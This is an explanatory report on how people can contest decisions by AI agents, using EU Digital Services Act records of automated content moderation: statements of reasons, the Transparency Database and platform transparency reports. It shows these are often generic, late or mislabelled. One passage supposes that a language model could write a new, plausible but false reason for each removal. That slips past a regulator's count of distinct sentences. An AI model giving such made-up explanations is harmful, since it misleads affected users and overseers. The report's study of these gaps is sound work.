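# Contesting the Actions of AI Agents: Lessons from Large-Scale Records of Automated Platform Decisions

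## What the platform records contain and why they matter for AI agents

When an AI agent wrongs a person, that person needs a way to find out about it, object, and have it corrected. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as sending messages, changing records or making payments, without someone approving each step. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. An affected person is anyone whose interests its actions affect, including people who did not appoint the agent and may not know it exists.

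Suppose a landlord has an agent sort the enquiries about a flat, and two of the enquirers share a surname. When one withdraws, the agent removes the other from the list by mistake. The landlord is the principal, and the removed enquirer is an affected person, who will probably assume that the flat went to somebody else. Contestability is the practical ability of an affected person to learn of a decision or action, challenge it, have it reviewed and have it corrected if it is wrong. This enquirer lacks that ability even if she is entitled to a review, because nobody has told her that she was removed.

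The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law, requires online platforms in the European Union to give reasons when they restrict content or accounts, to hear challenges, and to report the results. This makes content moderation, the work of deciding which posts, product listings and accounts stay up, the best-documented precedent for contesting what an AI agent does. Software makes many of these decisions without a human. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users had appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms, which reversed 30% of them.

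*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) calls the DSA's statement of reasons the most developed existing record of individual decisions with prescribed content. Brandes also points out that a record is only a precondition for contesting a decision. People can't contest a rule or an input that was never recorded, but a record alone doesn't give them a right to contest it or a procedure for doing so. The DSA also provides a procedure, so the record and the procedure can be studied together.

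The analogy between platform decisions and agent actions has limits. A platform restricts material on its own service, under its own terms, and can usually contact the user, while an agent can act inside other people's systems and harm someone its principal has never heard of.

### One removed post, step by step

In a hypothetical case, Ana, who collects old kitchen tools, posts a photograph of a butcher's knife on a large social network. Software classifies the knife as a prohibited product and removes the post.

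Article 17 requires the platform to give Ana a statement of reasons for its decision no later than the date the restriction begins. The statement must say what the platform did to the post and, where relevant, for how long and in which countries. It must also give the facts the platform relied on, including, where relevant, whether someone reported the post or the platform found it on its own initiative, and disclose any use of automated means. It must name the law or the clause of the platform's terms, explain why the photograph violates it, and set out how Ana can seek redress. Article 17 also requires that the information reasonably allow her to use those routes.

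A platform must give the user a statement when it removes a post, shows it to fewer people, cuts off payments, or suspends an account. It doesn't have to if it has no electronic contact details for the user, or if the content is deceptive high-volume commercial material (roughly, spam).

Article 24(5) then requires the platform to send the decision and the statement to the Commission for a public database, without undue delay and without personal data. No one reviews the decision at this step. The public copy contains less than Ana's. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it omits the moderated content and the redress options. Some statements never reach the database, because cloud and web hosts must give their users reasons but only online platforms, which spread users' material to the public, must file copies. Article 19 also exempts micro and small enterprises from filing,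 and from the complaint and dispute duties described below, unless they run a very large online platform (one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU).

Ana can now complain to the platform itself. Article 20 gives her at least six months from the day the platform informs her of its decision, and she can complain electronically and free of charge. The company that took the post down also decides the complaint, but it cannot leave the decision to software alone and must have qualified staff supervise it. If the complaint gives sufficient grounds to think that the photograph breaks no rule, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. Either way, it must send Ana a reasoned decision. People who report a post that the platform then leaves up can use the same system. The platform presumably keeps a file on Ana's complaint, but the complaint appears in public only as part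 of a total.

Ana can next go to a dispute settlement body under Article 21, choosing one that national regulators have certified. (The article covers disputes "including" those the internal system left unresolved, which suggests that she could also come here directly.) The body must be independent of platforms and users, and its members' pay cannot depend on who wins. It normally has 90 days to decide, with up to 90 more for highly complex disputes. Ana pays nothing or a nominal fee, and if she wins, the platform pays the body's fees and her reasonable expenses. The ruling binds neither side, so the platform may decline to follow it. The body sends the ruling to both parties and reports yearly totals to the regulator that certified it. The platform must publish how many such disputes it had, how they ended, and the share in which it carried out the ruling.

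Ana can also go to court at any stage, and a judge can issue a ruling that binds the platform. However, the case law has not yet settled whether individuals can sue platforms for breaching the DSA, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), a running summary of the law updated in October 2026. The record at this step is the court's judgment. Articles 15 and 24, which set out what platforms must report, do not list lawsuits by users.

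### The database and the reports

Anyone outside the dispute can use two public sources: the Transparency Database, which records individual decisions with one row for each statement of reasons, and the transparency reports, which give totals. The database has run since 25 September 2023, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*.

Platforms fill in most of a database row by choosing from fixed lists, which the European Commission's *API and Schema* sets out in full. For Ana's photograph, the platform would select "removal of content", a ground (illegal, or incompatible with its terms), a category such as unsafe or prohibited products, and a content type. It would enter the countries concerned, the date of the post and the date the restriction began. It would state whether it acted on a notice or on its own initiative, whether automated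 means detected the post, and whether the decision itself was fully automated, partially automated or not automated. It would explain the decision in free text, with up to 5,000 characters for the facts and up to 2,000 for why the content breaks the rule. The row has no field for a complaint or a reversal, so a researcher who later finds it cannot tell whether Ana objected or whether the photograph went back up.

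On 26 September 2023, the day after the database opened, the European Commission logged 3,119,735 statements. The database's front page now shows 3,804,771,378 statements from 367 active platforms over a rolling 180 days, or about 21 million a day. By the Commission's count, 43% of these decisions were fully automated.

A few marketplaces supply most of the rows, so a percentage for the entire database, such as the 43%, reflects shopping listings more than posts like Ana's. The project *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons* puts Google Shopping's product delistings at hundreds of millions a month, while Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected 630 million statements from the eight largest social networks for the whole second half of 2025. The percentage also mostly reflects private rules, since by the European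 Commission's count, platforms took 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms and conditions.

Rows also get harder to access as they age. Under the European Commission's *Data Retention Policy* (2024), a statement is removed from the search page after 180 days, and the daily download files go into cold storage after 540 days. Only aggregated statistics remain on display for five years. Ana's row would leave the search page at about the time her minimum period for complaining ends, so anyone studying late complaints has to use the download files.

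The transparency reports cover what the rows lack, but only in aggregate. Under Article 15, a platform must report the number of complaints it received, the basis for them, its decisions on them, the median time it took to decide and the number of decisions it reversed. It must also give indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of its automated tools, which do not depend on anyone having complained. Article 24 requires platforms to report disputes taken to outside bodies as well. Most providers report once a year, and very large platforms report twice.

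Until 2025 these reports varied widely in layout and categories, which made companies hard to compare. Implementing Regulation 2024/2835 introduced a common format. According to the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations*, providers had to start collecting data for the new templates on 1 July 2025, and the database's categories changed on the same day to match. Very large platforms now report on January to June and on July to December. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reporting rules under the Digital Services Act now in effect* (2025) gives their deadlines as the end of August and the end of February, with a yearly February deadline for all other providers. The first reports in the common format came out in February 2026 and the second round in August.

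Because the format is shared and machine-readable, a researcher can use a program to compare a platform's totals with its rows. Trujillo and colleagues did this for the first set of reports and found data quality problems at all eight networks. Inconsistencies between the totals and the rows were still on the agenda when the Commission met the very large platforms on 2 December 2026.

### Made, explained, challenged, corrected

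A record may show that a decision was made, explained, challenged or corrected. These are separate facts, and the two public sources cover them unevenly.

| What a record may show | Database row | Transparency report |
|---|---|---|
| A decision was made | Yes, one row per statement | Yes, as a total |
| It was explained | Yes, in the platform's own words and without the content | No |
| It was challenged | No field | Yes, as totals of complaints and disputes |
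| It was corrected | No field | Yes, as a total of reversals |

None of the four implies the next. Ana's row shows that the platform filed an explanation, but the explanation may still be boilerplate. The total number of complaints shows that some users objected, but it leaves out those who gave up or never read the notice. A decision can also be "corrected" without undoing all its effects. A reversal puts the photograph back, but if Ana lost a buyer for the knife in the meantime, neither source records that. And since the rows have no field for challenges and the reports contain no individual cases, an outsider cannot follow any single decision from removal to restoration.

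The same four facts are separate in the landlord's case. His agent would probably leave a log entry in which the enquiry changes from "open" to "withdrawn". That entry would show only that the agent acted. An explanation would have to identify the message that the agent read as a withdrawal. To challenge the change, the enquirer would have to hear about it and have somewhere to send her objection. To correct the mistake, somebody would have to put her back on the list while the flat is still free, and the log would have to show that they did.

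## Judging whether a statement of reasons explains the decision

A platform can file a statement for every decision and still leave its users guessing. To judge a statement, ask whether the user can learn five things from it: which content the platform acted on, which rule it applied, which facts it relied on, whether software was involved, and how to object. Article 17 covers all five, and a user who lacks one of the answers usually loses a line of argument. If Ana doesn't know which rule the platform applied to her photograph, she can't argue that the rule doesn't cover it. (The same questions would fit a notice from the landlord's agent to the enquirer it removed.)

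The public database has fields for four of the five. The European Commission's schema separates the fields that a platform must complete from those it may leave empty:

| Question | Must complete | May leave empty |
|---|---|---|
| Which content? | Type of content, date of posting | Language, product barcode number |
| Which rule? | Illegal or against the terms; one category from a fixed list; the law or clause | Link to the clause, extra categories, keywords such as "nudity" |
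| Which facts? | Facts relied on; why the content breaks the rule; whether a notice prompted the decision | Who sent the notice |
| Was software involved? | Detection: yes or no. Decision: fully, partially or not automated | – |
| How to object? | No field | No field |

The software that receives the rows rejects any row that is missing a required field or has a value that isn't on the list. But the schema sets a maximum length for the text fields and no minimum, so a platform can fill in every required text field with sentences that would fit any of its decisions.

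### The legal standard

Article 17(4) requires the information to be easy to understand and "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances". *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) points out that the DSA supplies no benchmark for that phrase. In practice, then, each platform decides how specific to be. A company that makes millions of decisions a day can argue that a standard text is all that is reasonably possible. If its classifier produces only a label and a score, the company may also have little else to offer. The wording doesn't settle whether "reasonably possible" excuses a company that built its system that way, which seems to me the hardest question in the clause.

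*Complaint against Meta Platforms Ireland Limited* (2025) sets out a much stricter reading. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a Berlin civil-rights group, filed it with the Irish regulator on behalf of a Facebook user. The group argues that the platform must name the exact clause, identify the part of the content at issue, and explain why that part breaks the clause. If the platform flags a satirical video as hate speech, for example, it must say which passage is the problem and why. Because the group is arguing a case and relies heavily on German legal commentaries, a regulator or court may require less.

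The best-known court case concerns a platform that withheld its reasons. *The DSA's first shadow banning case* (Leerssen, 2024) describes a ruling of 5 July 2024 in which the Amsterdam District Court awarded damages to Danny Mekić, a legal academic. X had restricted the visibility of his account without telling him, a practice known as shadow banning. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, X first gave him a general reply that its automated systems might have triggered a temporary restriction. He did not learn until January 2024 that X had wrongly associated one of his posts with child sexual exploitation. In the translated judgment published by Columbia Global Freedom of Expression (2024), he asks for the reason, scope and duration of the restriction, which is roughly what a statement should have contained from the start. A court can more easily condemn a platform for withholding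 reasons for months than for giving vague ones on time.

### A typical entry, field by field

Facebook's entries show what vague means in practice. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte looked at the decisions on content that Facebook had filed over six months, under thirteen different categories, and found the same generic wording in all of them. Suppose that Facebook had removed Ana's photograph and filed its usual entry under the product category:

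| Field | Typical entry | What Ana could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Unsafe or illegal products | Guess that software took the knife for merchandise |
| Ground | Incompatible with the terms | Leave the law on knives out of her complaint |
| Facts | The content violates the terms | Nothing |
| Clause | "Sections 3.2" of the terms of service | Very little |
| Explanation | The content is incompatible with the ground cited | Nothing |
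| Automation | Varies from entry to entry | Point out that no person had looked, if the decision was fully automated |

The clause would tell Ana only that she had broken some Facebook rule, which she already knew, even though it looks like the most useful part of this entry. Section 3.2 prohibits anything "unlawful, misleading, discriminatory, or fraudulent", among many other things. It also covers violations of the company's other policies, including its Community Standards, Advertising Policies and Commerce Policy, each of which has its own long list of prohibitions.

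She could still make a sensible guess and write that the knife is an antique and that she isn't selling it, but this wouldn't help if the rule bans pictures of certain knives whether or not they are for sale. She couldn't correct a factual mistake, such as a misread caption, because the entry contains no facts about her post. She also couldn't tell whether the software had misclassified the photograph or had correctly applied a rule she dislikes, which would call for different complaints. She could complain to the regulator that the statement doesn't meet the requirements of Article 17. If she won, she would get a better statement, but that alone wouldn't restore the photograph.

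A short statement can pass the test. The platform could tell Ana, "Our software identified a knife offered for sale in your photograph of 3 May. Our Commerce Policy bans the sale of weapons. No person reviewed this decision. You can complain here until 3 November." She could reply in one line that nothing in the post is for sale. The platform could also include the facts and the rule in the public row without revealing anything personal about her.

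Longer statements aren't necessarily more specific. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte's *Complaint against TikTok Technology Limited* reproduces the paragraph that TikTok files when it removes a post as hate speech. The paragraph opens by saying that TikTok respects its users' differences, then summarises the rule against attacking people over protected attributes, and states that automated measures detected the violation and played a part in the decision. It discloses the use of automation clearly and explains the rule fairly well, but a user still can't tell which words TikTok objected to or which group it thought they attacked. When TikTok bars a video from its main recommendation feed, its standard text lists four kinds of unsuitable content, from "Behavioral Health" to "Regulated Goods", and the user has to work out which one applies.

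### How common the generic statement is

*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) is the most complete early study and covers every very large platform that was filing statements at the time. It compares the database's fields with the requirements of Article 17, then analyses the 131 million statements that platforms submitted over ten days in November 2023. The facts field mostly contained templates. Google Shopping used one standard text in 99.5% of its statements. TikTok wrote in 98.5% of its statements that it had acted after "own-initiative investigations", which describes how the case began but gives no facts about the post. Facebook and Instagram used two sentences for this field, one for content and one for accounts. The sentence for content was "This content was determined to violate terms of use."

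The optional link to the rule was empty 99.9% of the time. Even when Facebook marked content as illegal, it cited section 3.2 of its own terms as the legal ground.

AliExpress was the exception and gave sellers specific reasons, for instance that they had selected the wrong brand name for a product or that a product too closely resembled a particular logo. It accounted for about 0.5% of the statements, which is still some 65,000 a day, so specific reasons are possible at that volume. They are easier for a marketplace to give than for a social network, because a listing includes a brand and a product name that software can check. However, most of AliExpress's explanations were in Chinese, which would not help many European researchers.

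These figures describe the database's first months, and more than half of the rows came from Google Shopping. But the practice continued, and Facebook was still citing "sections 3.2" when the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte complained in April 2025.

Kaushal and colleagues also found that platforms based 99.8% of the decisions on their own terms, which fits the European Commission's figure of 99% for the first half of 2025. The rules that matter are therefore usually ones the platform wrote and can change, so a user needs the exact clause even more than someone accused of breaking a published law would. These percentages don't measure vagueness, because a decision based on a platform's terms can have an excellent explanation. They also don't show that 99% of the restricted content was legal, because a platform may rely on its terms when the content also breaks the law, and the field for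 saying so is optional.

*Linking Transparency and Accountability* (Esser and Spanakis, 2025) comes closest to testing what a reader can work out from a statement of reasons. Esser and Spanakis collected about 1.2 billion of TikTok's statements and found that ten explanations covered more than 85% of them. They then split TikTok's policies into 124 passages and drew 100 statements at random. Two legal research assistants read each statement, picked the passage it seemed to rest on, and rated how clear and detailed it was. The assistants often disagreed, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.243, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

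If people with legal training can't agree on what a statement refers to, most users are unlikely to work it out. Users do know the post, which the assistants never saw, and that may narrow the possibilities. The policies are also partly at fault, because several of TikTok's clauses could plausibly cover the same conduct.

Esser and Spanakis also tried to automate the matching. Their best method combined keyword search with a language model's measure of similarity in meaning, and it ranked the assistants' chosen passage first 71% of the time. When asked to name a single passage, GPT-4o chose the assistants' passage 40% of the time. Newer models would probably do better, but even they couldn't supply the reason that TikTok left out. They would find the clause that best fits TikTok's wording, and TikTok may have applied a different one. A tool like this can still help a user prepare a complaint.

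### The public row and the user's notice

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the public rows, but the duty to explain concerns the notice that the user receives, which can differ. The public rows omit redress options, which the European Commission considers relevant only to the person who receives the statement. In the TikTok study, the assistants found no clear information on how to object in 98% of their ratings, but TikTok may have given every one of those users a working complaint link.

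The same caution applies, less strongly, to the other four questions. A company could say its rows are so bare because the public copy can't include personal data. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte answers that a platform can name the part of a post that broke a rule without identifying anyone. It adds that the law requires the platform to file the same reasons it gave the user, minus the personal data. On this argument, Facebook is breaking Article 24(5) if its notices are much better than its rows, and Article 17 if they are just as bare.

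That is a good argument for a regulator to investigate, but a researcher can't tell from it which breach has occurred. The rows prove that several large platforms file generic reasons, and they make it likely that users receive generic reasons too. Proving the second point would require a sample of real notices. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte attached four to its TikTok complaint, concerning two age-restricted videos and two suspended accounts, and describes them as equally vague. Four notices chosen by a complainant can illustrate a problem but can't show how common it is. To test this properly, researchers would need to collect notices from many users, pair each with its public row, and have people who can see the original post answer the five questions for both.

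### Fixed categories or free text

Some of the vagueness may come from the form itself. A fixed category records the kind of rule applied, but not why it applied to a particular post. For example, a list of harms can't record why a moderator took a joke for an insult. Broad categories don't even identify the kind of rule. In *EU Should Improve Transparency in the Digital Services Act*, ITIF, an American technology think tank critical of the DSA, examines one day of statements from July 2024. Its main complaint is about the category "scope of platform service", which could mean nudity, a prohibited product or a post in an unsupported language.

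In the July 2025 revision, the Commission renamed that category "other violation of provider's terms and conditions". It now heads the list of most reported violations on the front page of the *DSA Transparency Database*. The database's *Search “Statements of reasons”* page displayed 50 consecutive rows from 10 May 2026, and 35 carried this label. These rows give a fair idea of what someone browsing the database will see, though they aren't a representative sample.

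Ranucci and colleagues argue that the form makes this easy. Anyone who breaks a specific rule has also broken the platform's terms, so the catch-all is always a true description. Its keywords also overlap with the specific categories. A platform could file Ana's knife under prohibited products, or under "other violation" with the keyword for goods it doesn't permit, and no rule specifies which to choose.

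Ranucci and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 sort passages from 447 policy documents of 31 large services into the database's seventeen categories. The model used the catch-all more than any other category, in 21.4% of its assignments, even though it had no reason to avoid regulatory scrutiny or save effort. I would put little weight on this result, because when one of the researchers labelled 75 of the passages by hand, she agreed with only about 30% of the specific categories the model assigned and 12% of its uses of the catch-all. The researchers themselves rely more on the overlap in the published categories, which anyone can check. They are less convincing when they cite the 99.8% figure as the share of statements filed under the catch-all, since it counts every decision based on a platform's terms, including those with a precise category.

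The form is at most part of the explanation, because platforms use it so differently. Both complaints by the German group cite an analysis by *Der Spiegel* of the last quarter of 2024. Facebook gave a general violation of its rules as the main reason in 92.8% of cases, and TikTok did so in 44.3%. The two companies deal with different material, which may account for part of the gap, but both chose from the same list, and TikTok chose a more specific entry in more than half of cases.

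The argument for fixed fields is that there are too many statements to read. At five seconds each, reading one day's 21 million statements would take more than 3,600 people a full working day. The texts also come in many languages. TikTok alone gave its grounds in 31 during the ten days that Kaushal and colleagues studied. In *Trading nuance for scale?*, Papaevangelou and Votta (2025) used the fixed fields to compare 439 million statements that eight social platforms filed between September 2023 and January 2024. They found that platforms applied 99% of the decisions uniformly across the EU or the wider European Economic Area. Automated decisions tended to be faster than manual ones and were less often limited to particular countries.

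No one could have learned that by reading free text, but the study also shows the limits of fixed fields. The link between automation and speed doesn't prove that automation makes decisions faster, because platforms may automate the easy cases, and the data doesn't show which cases were easy. Papaevangelou and Votta also couldn't examine how moderation differs by language, because platforms don't have to report the language of the content.

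Another objection to specific reasons, in any format, is that they help people who act in bad faith. Techdirt's *DSA Ruling* (2024), a commentary on the Mekić case, complains that platforms must now explain themselves to trolls. A spammer who learns exactly which phrase triggered a removal will change the phrase. The exemption for deceptive high-volume commercial content addresses part of this objection, and a platform can name the clause and the offending passage without describing how its software found them. Some users will still exploit what they learn, but Mekić's experience shows that a user who doesn't know what the platform suspects cannot clear up the suspicion.

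The choice between categories and free text is less stark than the dispute suggests. The database already has both, and the large platforms mostly paste the same few sentences into the free-text fields, which turns them into another set of fixed categories. Critics of the categories want to improve them rather than abolish them. ITIF wants clearer categories that separate illegal speech from speech that is merely harmful. Ranucci and colleagues want a mandatory field for the kind of rule, extra values for particular types of service, and less overlap between keywords. They also want the informative fields that are now optional to be mandatory.

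I would add a fixed code for the exact clause, which software could count, and one sentence on what in the post broke that clause, which the user could answer. A regulator could easily screen those sentences by counting how many different ones a platform uses, much as Esser and Spanakis did for TikTok. That check would catch pasted text, but not a language model that writes a new, plausible sentence for every removal, whatever the real reason was. To catch that, someone has to compare a sample of the sentences with the posts themselves and with what the platform's systems recorded when they made the decisions.

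## Checking the records against each other

Without access to a platform's internal records of post removals, outsiders can still compare two public accounts of those decisions: the rows in the Transparency Database and the platform's totals for the same half-year. The rows should roughly add up to the totals. If they don't, either one of the two is wrong or they count different things.

A researcher checks one platform and one half-year at a time. They count one kind of action in the database, such as restrictions that the platform imposed on its own initiative for breaches of its terms, and compare the count with the same figure in the transparency report. They then compare the share of those actions that the platform attributes to software in each source. Finally, they check the dates of the post, the decision and the filing to see how late the platform filed and whether the order of events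 is possible.

Each kind of action should be counted separately, because a combined total can make a large gap look moderate. For the second half of 2025, the database shows about 49 million own-initiative actions by YouTube under its terms, and YouTube's report shows about 78 million. The shortfall is all in users' own content, with 0.17 million actions in the database and 29.95 million in the report. For adverts, which YouTube reports separately, the two sources agree almost exactly.

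Researchers made these comparisons by hand until the common format arrived. In a 2026 study, Trujillo and colleagues compared the 630 million statements from the eight largest social networks with the networks' reports on action counts, notices and automation. They measured filing delays from the statements themselves.

### Where the counts agree

The table gives the number of actions, in millions, that platforms took on their own initiative from July to December 2025 for breaches of their terms. These actions make up most of the rows for most of the platforms.

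| Platform | Database | Report | Report divided by database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 | 0.9 |
| YouTube (adverts) | 48.98 | 48.25 | 1.0 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 | 1.1 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 | 1.1 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 | 1.5 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 | 27 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 | 29 |
| YouTube (user content) | 0.17 | 29.95 | about 180 |
| X | none | 20.87 | – |

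Facebook's two figures differ by about 7% and Pinterest's by about 9%, so large platforms can keep the two records close. But someone who used only the database to study how YouTube treats its users would miss more than 99% of the actions YouTube reported.

Platforms don't have to file a statement for most spam they remove, but their reports may still include those removals, so a missing row doesn't always mean that the platform broke the law. In *The DSA Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025) made the first systematic comparison of the two records, using the database's first 100 days. X had reported 2.05 million actions over 54 days but filed only 466,400 statements in the full 100 days. By X's own breakdown, 1.89 million of the reported actions were measures against accounts for platform manipulation and spam. If most of those were exempt, the shortfall would disappear.

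Spam may also explain part of YouTube's gap, and a researcher can test this by leaving spam out of the reported total. The exemption is a much weaker defence for X in 2025, because X filed no rows for own-initiative actions under its terms. The exemptions would therefore have to cover all 20.87 million actions it reported.

For actions that followed notices from other people, the database sometimes shows more than the platform reported. Snapchat filed 1.76 million rows for actions that followed a formal notice of illegal content, but reported only 2,961. It may have put ordinary user reports under the wrong heading. Moving all of those rows to the own-initiative column would bring Snapchat's database count there to about 2.4 million, still far below the 19.79 million in its report. YouTube reported 84 actions on notices from trusted flaggers, the expert organisations whose notices platforms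 must handle first, but filed one row.

### Automation labels

Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation for the second half of 2025 but labelled no statement fully automated.

They did the same in 2023. Facebook then reported that it had removed 46.68 million pieces of content automatically, or 94% of its removals, and explained that its artificial intelligence typically removes or demotes a post when "confident enough" of a violation. Yet it labelled nearly all its rows partially automated. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci suggest that Meta, which owns both networks, may count the people who check the accuracy of its tools as human involvement. They reject that reading because no person takes part in the decision itself, and they are right, at least from the user's point of view. If software alone removed Ana's photograph, a "partially automated" label would wrongly suggest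 to her that somebody had looked at it, even if a reviewer later tested the software on other posts.

X labelled nearly all its decisions as manual, but its records show that it made almost all of them on the day the user posted the content. People could hardly find and judge that much material so fast. An earlier edition of X's *DSA Transparency Report* also describes a different process, in which models flag content and the system "in some cases" acts on it without human review.

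Pinterest labelled 99% of its rows as manual detection followed by a partially automated decision, while reporting very high levels of solely automated moderation. For YouTube's adverts, the counts in the two sources match but the automation shares don't. Trujillo and colleagues measured the difference between the shares with Cohen's h, which runs from 0 for equal proportions to a maximum of about 3.14, and got 1.5. A platform's counts can therefore match even when its automation shares differ widely. TikTok reported 50% more actions than it filed, but its automation shares were close.

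The statistics that people quote depend on these labels. The database's front page lists 43% of decisions as fully automated. If Meta still labels its rows as it did in 2025, none of those decisions are from Facebook or Instagram.

### Dates

The law requires platforms to file "without undue delay". LinkedIn and Snapchat filed on the day of the decision, and YouTube usually filed a day later. TikTok's median delay was 17.6 days, and on 36 days it filed nothing. X's median delay was 30.9 days, and it filed almost nothing for the first 56 days of the half-year. Pinterest stopped filing for 16 days in October, then caught up within a week.

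Late filing also makes the counts less accurate. Trujillo and colleagues collected rows filed between July and December, so a decision that X made in late December and filed in January would be missing from their total. Late filing might account for a little of TikTok's gap, but it can't reduce 30 million actions to 0.17 million.

*When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) reports rows from TikTok, Facebook, Snapchat and LinkedIn with impossible dates, in which the platform restricted content before anyone had posted it. TikTok sent more than 12,000 of these on 10 May 2024, about 0.1% of its rows for that day. The share is tiny, but these rows would appear first if someone sorted the data to study the fastest decisions. The database could automatically reject them on arrival.

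### Checks against claims, calendars and earlier reports

The same study also compared the records with platforms' yearly risk assessments, which described special measures for the European Parliament elections of 6–9 June 2024, such as dedicated teams and closer monitoring. Tessa and colleagues looked for signs of these measures in 1.58 billion statements from March to October 2024 and found no marked change in the number or speed of decisions around the vote.

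This doesn't show that the platforms made the measures up. Extra staff or preventive work may leave no trace in a database of restrictions, and generic labels could hide a real change. LinkedIn provides the exception, which Shahi, Tessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database*, had already singled out. On 11 September 2024 it restricted an unusual number of comments and filed them under the category for harm to civic discourse or elections. Without that label, nobody outside LinkedIn could have connected the spike to an election. (The dates are weaker evidence. Both studies place the comments in mid-July, before the vote on the Commission's president on 18 July, but the delay they give, about 45 days, points to late July.)

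Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025), in *From Reports to Reality*, added two checks that need only the reports. They applied them to Instagram's first four reports, which all predate the common format. First, they checked whether the categories in a report add up to its total. In the first report, the named categories accounted for 4.9 million of 76.3 million removals, and the total included the rest as unspecified "other violations". Second, they checked whether the figures make sense over time. Instagram's removals fell from 76.3 million in the first report to 6.8 million in the fourth, and Instagram didn't explain why.

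They also compared the account terminations in the reports with the database:

| Instagram report | Terminations reported | Recorded in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 15.4 million | 9.0 million |
| Third | 18.0 million | 12.6 million |
| Fourth | 18.5 million | 23.7 million |

(The first report mostly covers months before the database opened.) If Instagram were only leaving rows out of the database, the number in its reports would always be higher than the number in the database, but in the last period it is lower. Instagram's reports count "terminations", while its rows list "restrictions", which might be temporary. That difference alone would make the database figure higher in every period, which it is not. Instagram probably changed how it counted or filed, but the change can't be identified from the public figures.

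### What has improved since 2023

The common template solved the problems that a template can solve, but other faults from the first months remained in late 2025, and some had grown.

| Early fault | Second half of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Reports used different formats, categories and periods | Largely fixed |
| Snapchat credited notices to trusted flaggers before the EU had any | Fixed: 390 rows, 407 reported actions |
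| TikTok reported 45% of removals as automated, against 95% in its rows | Mostly fixed |
| Facebook and Instagram labelled no decision fully automated | Unchanged |
| X labelled its decisions manual and made on the day of posting | Almost unchanged |
| Platforms had to file action against an account under "other" | Unchanged: over 75% of Meta's rows |
| TikTok's filing delay rose to eight days on average | Worse: median of 17.6 days |
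| X usually filed on the day of the decision | Much worse: median of 30.9 days |

Pinterest's records also became less consistent. Its 2023 report distinguished manual, hybrid and automated decisions, much as the database does, and Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci rated it the most consistent of the eight platforms. By late 2025 it had the largest gap in automation shares.

The reports can also change after publication. Snap, which owns Snapchat, released its report for the second half of 2025 on 27 February 2026 and replaced it on 1 April with the *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026). Anyone who repeats a comparison has to know which version the first researcher used.

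### Why the records disagree

Different definitions are the most innocent explanation for a gap between the records, and the platforms themselves describe some. LinkedIn and Pinterest state that they record content that breaks both the law and their rules as a violation of their terms. X states that it does not act on its own initiative against content on the grounds that it is illegal. If definitions explain a gap, the platform should be able to write down the rule behind each figure, and an auditor who applies both rules to the same internal log should get both published numbers.

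A second possibility is that separate teams or systems produce the two records. Trujillo and colleagues suspect this is the case at X. On their five-point scale for data quality, X scored 1.0 for its database rows and 4.67 for its report, tied with Facebook and Instagram for the best report. Facebook and Instagram, by contrast, label their rows almost identically and stopped filing on the same two days in July, which suggests a shared system. An auditor could confirm that separate systems are the cause by following a sample of decisions through both and seeing where some drop out.

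The form itself causes some errors. Snapchat doesn't generally track the language of content, it explained, so it gave figures by country where the template requires them by language. TikTok and YouTube did the same. When several platforms make errors in the same field, the field's design is a likely cause, and the errors should stop once the Commission changes it. But a badly designed form doesn't explain missing rows well, because a platform can nearly always choose "other" and file.

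The remaining explanation is false reporting, which comparing public figures cannot prove. For decisions that X labels manual, its internal logs should show whether a reviewer opened each item before X acted on it. If nobody did, the label is false, but the cause might be a default setting that no one changed. To show intent, an investigator would need messages or instructions from people who knew the labels were false. X has kept these labels since 2023 despite repeated published criticism, so an unnoticed mistake is now hard to believe, but indifference would explain them as well as deceit would.

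The companies hold most of this evidence. Tessa, Amram and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation*, point out that comparing the reports with the database tests only whether a platform's records are consistent with each other. They propose testing whether the records are true and complete by using Article 40 of the DSA, which lets regulators and approved researchers request a platform's data. An examiner would rebuild the statements from the original content and its metadata, then compare them with those the platform filed. However, researchers have had trouble getting such data because of unclear request forms and slow replies.

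According to the European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*, the Commission and national regulators met with the very large platforms and search engines on 2 December 2026. They discussed the report format, the category labels, the quality of the data and the inconsistencies between the two sources. The participants said they were committed to publishing "the most accurate data possible". The Commission's summary contains no explanation for any particular inconsistency and no deadline for fixing one.

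Trujillo and colleagues want clearer definitions of automation and an automatic check of every report before publication. Such a check would catch a wrong language code or a total that doesn't add up, but not a plausible false label, such as "manual".

### A second source

Outside sources can reveal errors in a platform's reports. For the second half of 2025, YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, a country of 18 million people. Trujillo and colleagues compared this figure with official population statistics and found that it was 1.65 times the possible maximum, even after they added every business and a monthly average of foreign tourists to the population. Google, YouTube's owner, complains that the Commission gives no precise guidance on counting users, and says that privacy limits on tracking people across devices may cause overcounting. But the figures cover signed-in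 users, for whom double counting should be easier to avoid.

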